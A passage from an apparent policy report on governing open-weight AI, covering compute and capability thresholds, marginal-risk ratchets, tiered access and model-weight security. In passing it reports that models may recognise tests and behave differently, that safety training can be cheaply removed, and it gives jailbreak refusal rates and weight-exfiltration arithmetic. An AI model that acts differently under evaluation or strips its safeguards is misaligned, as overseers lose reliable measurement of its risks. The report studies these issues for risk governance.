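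The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training them took more than 10²⁶ operations. The boundary between the tiers therefore moved as more powerful models became widely available. Suppose a closed model above the threshold is the only one that can build a certain kind of exploit, so its weights need a licence. Once another developer publishes the weights of a more powerful model, the closed model no longer needs a licence. Keeping its weights from foreign buyers would no longer achieve much, because they could download something better.

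How far the boundary moves depends on whether officials judge how "powerful" a model is by its training compute or its test results. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index but used only about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ in training compute. Its publication would leave the boundary at 10²⁶ if officials compared compute, but would lift the restrictions on every closed model up to nearly GPT-5's level if they compared test results. Comparing test results follows diffusion much more closely, but it turns a compute threshold into a judgment about capability.

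Either way, the boundary would move when the capability spreads, even if defences are not ready. In the earlier example, the export control would end six months before the water utilities had replaced their equipment. The control could prevent theft or sale from ending the lag sooner, but any developer could still end it lawfully by publishing a comparable model.

*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. This is a fair criticism of the control as a barrier to diffusion, since people usually get a dangerous capability from an open-weight model. It applies less to the security conditions, which would have protected closed weights during the months before anyone published an equivalent. Requiring a licence for publication would have lengthened L more, but only for developers within reach of US law, and it would have given up the benefits that BIS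 wanted to keep.

An earlier report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had advised the government to watch for changes in that balance. It recommended monitoring the capability gap between open and proprietary models, and comparing signs of risk with set thresholds before changing policy. BIS used the best open model to decide when to release closed weights from its controls, but its rule had no mechanism for deciding when an open model had become too dangerous to publish.

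### The withdrawal

Companies never had to obey the rule's main requirements, which were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, under the new Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO, Congress's audit office, found a year later in its legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still formally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps needed to remove it. BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

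Meanwhile, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to particular advanced models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the precedent could reach well beyond the one or two developers concerned. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, noted that the controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came after their release, and that acting so late may fail, particularly with open models. A compute threshold would at least have identified large models during training. Federal controls still don't cover open-weight models, and Tech Brew reports that a White House framework for reviewing new models, issued in August 2026, also excludes them. Tech Brew suggests the main reason was to encourage American companies to build more open models.

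The November rule that replaced the Diffusion Framework controls chips but not model weights. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule sets this limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed.

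At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 such chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. They could perform the number of operations that Epoch estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model but a smaller one to training a model a few months behind the frontier, especially if a customer can rent from several data centres that are not linked. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously told cloud companies that selling computing power was not itself an export.

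### How fast the possible thresholds drift apart

A threshold set at 10²⁶ FLOP today can follow either of the targets that Toner distinguishes, the frontier or a fixed capability, but it cannot follow both for long. If the compute used at the frontier grows by a factor f each year and the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor e, the ratio between the two thresholds after t years is

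**D = (f × e)ᵗ**

Suppose that compute at the frontier grows fivefold each year and that both thresholds start at 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares the case where the compute needed for the capability falls sixfold each year with the case where it falls threefold.

| Years | Frontier threshold | Capability threshold, sixfold fall | Ratio | Capability threshold, threefold fall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
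| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 225 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 27,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,375 |

These rates are assumptions. The threefold fall is closer to the older evidence from image recognition, which implies a factor of about 2.5 a year. With a 2.5-fold annual fall, the two thresholds would still be about 156 times apart after two years. The calculation also assumes that the first developer to reach the capability used no more compute than necessary. First developers often use more, so the capability threshold may have to start lower.

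The frontier threshold suits a government that wants early warning, because it directs evaluators to the models most likely to have new abilities, which can lengthen the forecast lead, F. But it does not keep older dangerous capabilities under control. After two years, a developer could reproduce the original capability with less than 1/800 of the compute that triggers the rule, and would not even have to report it.

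Denial has to use the capability threshold, and the falling cost of reaching that threshold shows why Toner expects denial to become intrusive. At the same assumed rental price, the compute for the original capability costs $140 million at the start. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the cost drops to about $3.9 million after two years and $640,000 after three, even if chips get no cheaper. A university laboratory or a small start-up might pay that for work unrelated to weapons, and a regulator would still have to inspect it.

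A threshold left at 10²⁶ soon stops serving either purpose. In the sixfold case, after two years it is 25 times too low to single out the frontier and 36 times too high to catch the original capability. The rule covers more companies each year as ordinary commercial models exceed the threshold, but it misses those that reproduce the dangerous capability with less compute.

Llama 3.1 is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model published eighteen months later, is below it by Epoch's estimate. An official who relied on compute alone would examine Llama 3.1 but not Kimi K2.5. The Commission can designate models below the threshold to deal with such cases, but officials have to notice them first.

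### What training compute leaves out

Even among models from one company, more training compute does not always mean more capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. OpenAI seems to have made GPT-5 more capable by putting more effort into post-training, in which a developer trains a model further to reason and follow instructions. If Epoch's speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

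Legislators can count post-training towards the total, as California and the EU do, but they still have to decide how much further training turns an existing model into a new one. BIS allowed approved data centres to fine-tune a covered model with up to 25 per cent of the operations used to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that used the same share of the original compute as DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1 would fall below both limits.

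Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than training it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute. No practical compute threshold would be low enough to cover this, so a regulator has to judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards.

A count of training operations also leaves out the compute used when people run the model. A user with a large budget may therefore get a model below the threshold to produce results that its developer never saw in testing. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Under the table's assumptions, a thousandfold increase is larger than the gap between the two thresholds after two years, but the research result applies only to particular data sets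 and tasks.

Specialised biology models are the hardest case for compute thresholds. The revoked US order set its threshold for them at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one. AlphaFold took about a thousandth of GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is still some 300 times below the biology threshold. A model can therefore lead the world in one branch of biology without coming near any threshold in the table of laws, although AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool and its small size does not show that it is dangerous.

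Lowering the thresholds until they cover small models would mainly burden legitimate users. Puri compared the computing needed for disinformation, fraud and deepfake campaigns with that needed for ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Each of the ordinary tasks required more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit strict enough to block the campaigns would block the ordinary work first. The comparison covers access to computing in general, including for running models, so it counts most directly against tighter chip controls. But it also implies that officials could not identify harmful uses by looking for unusually high compute use.

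### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. They value it because it is related to capability and risk, outsiders can verify it, and developers know it early.

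The strength of this defence depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. If crossing it only triggers an evaluation, the developer of a harmless large model loses some time and money, whereas a ban on release would deprive everyone of a useful model. A measure with many false alarms can therefore be good enough to start an investigation but too crude to set the tier boundary. The laws in force reflect this by attaching duties to their thresholds instead of prohibitions.

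The compute filter's other error, missing a dangerous model, is harder to excuse because nobody then examines the model. Toh and Jain propose that training compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". In their scheme, a regulator considers a model's training compute, test results, ability to act independently and field of use, and assigns it to the most restricted tier that any of these indicates. A model trained with little compute can therefore still be placed in a strict tier. This solves the problem in principle, but somebody must still test the small models, and their developers are the least likely to have staff for it.

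Goemans and colleagues likewise want to keep rules for individual models and add rules for the companies that develop them, the systems built around them and the cloud services they run on. A cloud company can see when a customer uses a lot of computing power, whether to train a model or to run one, so it could notice some of the activity that a training threshold misses, unless the attacker uses their own hardware.

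The most useful threshold for the two-tier strategy would probably follow the frontier and require notice before training ends. In the example at the start of this section, a developer who reported the planned run on its first day would give evaluators 100 days to prepare tests and try early versions of the model. That could add about three months to F if the tests reveal a dangerous capability and the results reach the people who must defend against it. The notice would add no time for a capability that first appears in a small model or an improved older one.

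## Drawing the line by capability, and deciding when to move it

Evaluators can use training compute to choose which models to test, but a capability threshold sets how dangerous a model must be before its developer restricts it. To set a threshold, a developer or regulator starts with a threat, such as a novice making a known virus with a model's help, and chooses tests of the skills that the threat requires. It then decides the level of skill at which restrictions apply.

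### How developers set their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two capability levels, High and Critical.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for instance by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

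A High model needs protection against theft, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Those safeguards can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users or limiting access to trusted ones. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

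OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, but initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber functions (*Safety overview*, 2026).

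Astra was released only 27 days after the first public warning, so reaching the highest level did not keep it off the market for long, though it had more effect on the terms of access. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

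*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of the 2025 framework, objected that the framework was a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. The events of 2026 support this objection, since OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needed and judged that Astra had them in the same weeks that it was rewriting the framework.

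Anthropic distinguishes between models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and those that can help with new ones (CB-2). In 2025, under an earlier scale, it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, even though the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

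One company's capability levels do not bind other companies. *Beyond the Binary* points out that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in May 2025, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general capability index that July. General scores don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4. But outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic had not disclosed the specific tests and thresholds behind its decision about Opus 4.

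### Why test results can mislead

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, so the test could not measure any ability beyond that level. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

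OpenAI also relied on tests led by human experts. In one, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. Such tests are much closer to the Critical definition than benchmark scores are, but they require scarce experts and are hard for another company to repeat.

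Biology tests may also be close to a ceiling. OpenAI ran a test of laboratory knowledge before releasing gpt-oss-120b, and the best models scored within five percentage points of the estimated human expert level, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

Evaluators can also underestimate a model if they don't work hard enough at elicitation, which means bringing out the model's abilities. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, using the highest settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better elicitation method. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, its framework adds further training to the tests, since attackers could do the same. Some models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

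The result also depends on the tools and permissions around the model. OpenAI's published exploit results for Astra came from Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, not from the configuration that ordinary users get. A threshold for a hosted model (one that users reach through the developer's servers) can apply to each configuration separately. This isn't possible for an open-weight model, because an attacker can choose the configuration.

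In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common capability limits for all companies. Each company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before its model passed a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. The proposal mainly concerns AI that outgrows human control. Perplexity is less suitable for a misuse threshold, because two models may predict text equally well when only one can build an exploit.

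### A threshold that includes society's defences

OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels describe what a model can do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, also covers the society into which a developer releases the model. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. They ask developers to judge four things together.

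The deployment environment is the setting where people use the model, including the rules and oversight that apply there. A hosting company can control much of this, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't.

The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A weaker group can benefit from a stronger one's work. For example, if a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model, ordinary users can download it.

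Enabling capability means the skills that make the harm possible, especially any skill the attack would fail without. An open-weight model should be judged by the most a well-resourced attacker could get it to do through further training. Developers therefore have to attack their own model before release and measure what it can do without its safeguards.

Societal resilience includes technical defences and public education, such as teaching people to recognise manipulation. The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience, the fourth, determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The framework provides no formula for this comparison and relies on an overall judgment.

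Suppose a model can identify the flaw that a new security patch fixes and build an attack on unpatched machines within a day. In a country whose hospitals install urgent patches overnight, most of these attacks would come too late. If hospitals in another country take three months, criminals could use the same model to attack them for most of that time. The first country could accept the model's release, while the second would have good reason to oppose it.

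But a developer can't publish weights in only one of these countries, because people in the other will download them too. The cautious option is to base the decision on the resilience of the least prepared country, but that could delay a useful model everywhere until the slowest hospitals have caught up. Basing it on the resilience of the developer's own country would shift the risk to people elsewhere who had no say in the decision. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model.

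The framework sorts models into three zones. The developer can fully release the weights of a green model if the remaining risk is acceptable even after others modify it. The developer releases a yellow model in stages, limits access to vetted researchers, or hosts the model while evaluating the weights. A red model has crossed a threshold, such as one for cyberattacks or biological threats, and the developer suspends its release.

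The yellow zone is the hardest to manage for an open-weight model, because the developer loses its controls once it publishes the weights, and attackers can easily undo safety training. Concordia AI and Z.ai consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data a more durable safeguard, since nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never learned. Even then, an attacker may be able to supply the missing information in a prompt. The two organizations conclude that open-weight models should have lower capability thresholds than hosted ones.

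The framework is more significant than a similar proposal from a company that never publishes weights, because Z.ai is a leading open-weight developer. It has accepted in writing that some models should stay unpublished, and it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 that August while security partners tested the model. However, the framework leaves the decision to the developer, which may lose customers by waiting. The framework also has no numerical scale for resilience, so a developer that wants to publish can assume that society is better prepared than it is.

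### Three rules for lifting a restriction

Besides a threshold for restricting a capability, the two-tier strategy needs a rule for lifting the restriction. One option is to lift it when an equivalent open-weight model exists. This rule is based on marginal risk, the additional risk a release creates given what people can already do without it. BIS used a version of this rule when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

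Another option is a fixed delay, similar to the year or two that Toner thinks many supporters of nonproliferation would accept. The last is to wait until society has certain defences in place. This comes closest to the reasoning of Concordia AI and Z.ai, because better defences let society absorb more risk.

The three rules can give very different answers for the same capability. Take the model that turns a published repair into an attack within a day, and suppose that:

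- a closed model first has this ability in month 0;
- a developer that ignores the rules could publish an equivalent model in month 5;
- the fixed delay is 12 months;
- hospitals will be able to install urgent repairs within two days from month 20.

| Rule for lifting the restriction | If the outside developer publishes in month 5 | If nobody breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent open-weight model exists | Month 5 | Never |
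| A fixed delay has passed | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Hospitals can install repairs within two days | Month 20 | Month 20 |

If the outside developer publishes, attackers have the capability from month 5 under every rule, 15 months before hospitals are prepared. The second and third rules then restrict only the developers that obey them. Those restrictions may still help a little, for instance by keeping cheaper or more reliable versions away from attackers, but they can't restore the delay.

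If every developer follows a rule that allows an open release only when an equivalent open model already exists, nobody can release the first one. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing their model with closed models as well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed models.

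This comparison treats a hosted model as though it were already available to everyone. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can withdraw published weights. A closed model that refuses to build exploits and bans people who ask for them is also less useful to a criminal than an equally capable open one. An assessment of marginal risk should therefore compare what an attacker can do with each model, not only the models' test scores.

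A fixed delay is easier to plan around, because hospitals would know they had until month 12 and developers would know when they could publish. But officials have to learn when the capability first appeared, which may be months before any public announcement. They also have to choose the delay's length before they know how hard the defensive work will be. In this example, 12 months is eight months too short, but it would be needlessly long for a flaw that everyone could repair in a week.

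Only the third rule depends on whether the defences are ready. To apply it, officials need a measurable condition, such as a certain share of hospitals installing urgent patches within two days, and someone independent to verify it. Slow hospitals could also delay everyone else's access, and some old equipment may never meet the condition. Without a deadline, the restriction could become the permanent control that Toner opposes.

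A combination would probably work better than any of the three alone. Officials could list the necessary defences at the start and set a review for month 12, when they would have to justify any extension by showing what work remained and who was doing it. The release of an equivalent open model would trigger an earlier review. Officials might then drop restrictions that no longer delayed anyone, but they should speed up the work at hospitals, because the capability would have spread before the defences were ready.

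### How marginal risk becomes a ratchet

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release. If criminals can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another one deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool and protects almost nobody. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step assessment for such decisions, which Kapoor and colleagues developed the same year. An assessor specifies the threat, then examines the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the difficulty of defending against it, and the uncertainties.

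Two of these steps concern defences, so the full method is much more demanding than checking a download site for a similar model. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier work on open models, they often found too little evidence to establish how much risk the models added. This finding does not show that the danger was small.

The trouble starts when developers apply the measure to a series of releases. Suppose that a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk from models already available. The first model raises the risk from 100 to 110, and the second may then raise it to 121. After n releases, the risk is

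**100 × 1.1ⁿ**

The eighth release brings the risk to 214. With one release every three months, the risk more than doubles in two years, even though no release breaks the rule. If the regulator had measured every model against the original 100, the second release would have failed. Nobody can measure risk this precisely, but the same problem arises whenever an evaluator compares each model only with the one before it.

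The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the way each open release shifts the baseline for the next to slowly boiling a frog. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope and oppose using earlier open releases to justify new ones. The gpt-oss release is an example. OpenAI compared the model with others already available, then released it for anyone to download, making it part of the new baseline. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues describe OpenAI's standard as "a moving target" and criticise the lack of outside oversight.

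Each developer can correctly argue that its own release changes little, yet the total risk still grows, even if no developer intends it. One solution is to compare every model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High level for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that provides dangerous help in 2027 will still be rated High, even if several open models already provide the same help.

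OpenAI's framework nevertheless lets it weaken its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If the other model has none, almost any safeguard would meet that last condition. The protection then depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgment of overall risk, made while a competitor offers a less restricted model.

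Resilience can slow the ratchet or reverse it, because a better-defended hospital is at less risk from every model, including those already published. In the numerical example, defences that halved the risk after the eighth release would cut it from 214 to 107. A regulator could then permit more capable models without exceeding a fixed limit of 110. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. It also advises companies and regulators to set a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing releases.

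### Moving a capability back up

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so an open-weight model can't return to the restricted tier. If a model is restricted by mistake, users lose only some months of access, but evaluators may discover a dangerous ability in an open-weight model when it is too late to withhold the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that a published model can move into the red zone, but hosting platforms, security agencies and the people at risk then have to respond.

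A developer has more options for a hosted model. Toh and Jain list monitoring use, limiting how much each customer can use, blocking accounts, updating safeguards and withdrawing the model completely. The developer can also move a single function to the restricted tier. For example, it could require an identity check for exploit development while keeping ordinary programming open to everyone.

A developer can also restrict a capability for some users only. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from Astra accounts that it considers high-risk. This could be useful if a new attack method appeared or if a defence that everyone relied on stopped working. In the earlier example, the developer could block requests to analyse a particular software repair until most hospitals had installed it.

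Such a restriction prevents misuse only if attackers have no good alternative. Once they can run an equivalent open model, moving the hosted model back to the restricted tier mainly removes a convenient option. It also risks blocking the hospital's own security staff, who are more likely than criminals to follow a company's rules. The restriction is most useful while the hosted model is still clearly better than open ones, and it should exempt defenders who can prove their identity.

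### More than two tiers

A two-tier system can force a choice between publishing a model openly and withholding it from nearly everyone. Some proposals add levels in between, but they differ on who should decide each model's level.

| Proposal | Levels of access | What determines the level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Open download; download by verified researchers; use without access to the weights; no release | Demonstrated safety against specific threats | Developers, following standards from AI safety institutes and other experts |
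| Toh and Jain | Learning; exploration; frontier | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record | Independent evaluation bodies |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Full release; staged or restricted release; suspension | The risk a release creates and society's resilience | The developer |

Özcan and colleagues, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, would leave most models open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it, as they already can with sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't expose the model's weights. If none of these options were safe, the developer would not release the model.

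The two middle levels differ greatly in their risk of misuse. An approved researcher who downloads the weights can copy them, and one leak would make the model available to everyone. In a sandbox, the operator keeps the weights and can end a session. With the same vetting, sandbox access is therefore much safer, although some research on a model's inner workings requires the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* gives AI safety institutes the main role in setting thresholds and test methods because formal international standards take too long. It also recommends that specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure help design the tests, and that governments supply classified knowledge where necessary. This would reduce developers' freedom to choose convenient tests. But the institutes have different priorities and most can't prevent a release, so their standards will have little effect on an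 unwilling developer unless governments make them binding.

Toh and Jain organise access by purpose. In their learning tier, anyone can download deliberately limited models and use them anonymously. In the exploration tier, researchers and businesses get more capable models, with identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only approved organisations can use frontier models, whose weights stay private.

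A developer can't get a powerful model into a lower tier by describing it as educational. A model that works for long periods with authority to act on its own, or that can acquire resources and create other agents, moves towards the frontier tier even if its test scores fit the exploration tier. A model's safety record affects access within its tier, and a model may temporarily move up a tier if attackers can remove its safeguards.

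Toh and Jain prefer to have independent evaluation bodies within each country assign the tiers, using common criteria published by an international body. They also consider giving the job to developers or legislators, but developers would be checking their own work, and laws are slow and imprecise. They acknowledge that some weights will leak and some developers will publish anyway, so they expect their system to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more difficult, not to end it.

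Their mathematical version leaves out society's defences, which matter for the two-tier strategy. It sets the widest permissible access as B(C, A, D, S), where C is capability, A is autonomy, D is the possible consequences in the model's field of use, and S combines its purpose with its safety record. If every hospital started installing security patches within two days, B would stay the same, and the model that attacks unpatched machines would remain in its old tier. A regulator could allow wider access by accepting more risk, but that would misdescribe the change, because the hospitals had reduced the risk. Adding resilience as a fifth term would let the boundary move when defences improve, provided that the evaluation bodies tested hospitals and other likely targets as well as models.

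## Restricting the top tier: weight security and vetted access

A restricted model helps the two-tier strategy only if defenders can use it before the capability spreads. The developer therefore has to protect the weights from theft and decide which users to admit. Theft of the weights can end the lag, L, overnight, and a badly chosen user can do harm during the lag.

### Guarding the weights

Stolen weights are valuable because the developer has already paid for the training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would pay only the cost of running the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND also said that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

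Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients of a model. They can fill terabytes, whereas an engineer could memorize the model's basic design and leave with it. Most staff can do their work without reading the full weights.

RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from exploiting software flaws to bribery. It then defined five security levels. Each level should stop a more capable class of attacker than the one below it, and includes all the measures of the lower levels.

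| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access through software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
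| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

The hardware limits at SL4 work because the weights are so large. If a model takes up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and its servers can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder would need 10¹² / 10⁵ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to copy it. That gives the security team time to notice. But a token of text takes up about four bytes, so the same connection can carry only 25,000 tokens a second to customers. A service that sends out a million tokens a second needs forty times the capacity, which would let an intruder copy the model in less than three days.

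RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and hardly burdened legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed the service. In the example, the limit suits a model with a few hundred approved users much better than one with millions, so vetted access can make weight security easier.

SL3 matters most for misuse, because it covers the criminals, terrorists and insiders whom Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to keep out. A state that steals a model may prefer to keep it secret, although its copy could leak. RAND also warned that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere; for example, excellent network security does not stop an employee from taking a bribe.

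It is hard to tell which level developers have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the companies' levels are not public. Even a published level would be open to dispute. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

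RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres. A written standard gives developers a target, but it is not evidence that any of them has met it.

Developers also have to protect what their researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 work, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some training methods. A rival who learns such a method still has to train a model, but may need much less compute. That would lower the cost C in the earlier replication formula immediately, rather than gradually through the yearly improvement g.

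### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect weight security doesn't stop distillation, because a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers without having the stronger model's weights. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights.

The new model learns only from the answers its developer has collected, so it may get better at programming but learn nothing about subjects nobody asked about. The risk of misuse depends on whether dangerous skills transfer too. A model that refuses to write exploits provides no examples of them, but a general improvement in programming could still make the new model more capable in cybersecurity.

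RAND's SL3 measures include limits on how much one account can use a model and monitoring for suspicious requests. Strict limits inconvenience large customers doing ordinary work. RAND's experts generally acknowledged they did not know how effective many of the AI-specific defences would be.

Outsiders find it hard to assess an accusation of distillation because the accuser is claiming both that a rival collected answers in bulk and that those answers improved the rival's model. Account records can show the bulk collection, but the accuser usually holds those records. Showing the improvement also requires evidence about how the rival trained its model.

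A surprisingly low training cost, such as Kimi K2.5's, is weak evidence that a developer copied a rival's model, because better algorithms could also explain it. Output that names the rival as the model's developer isn't conclusive either, because the model could have learned this from text on the public web.

Restricting access to a model also reduces distillation, since a rival has fewer answers to learn from. This protection weakens once the developer sells the model to everyone, even with safeguards against misuse, because those safeguards target dangerous requests and a rival can learn from the answers to harmless ones.

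### Project Glasswing

Vetted access lets defenders use a capability while attackers still lack it. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems with simulated attacks.

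Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Participants would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

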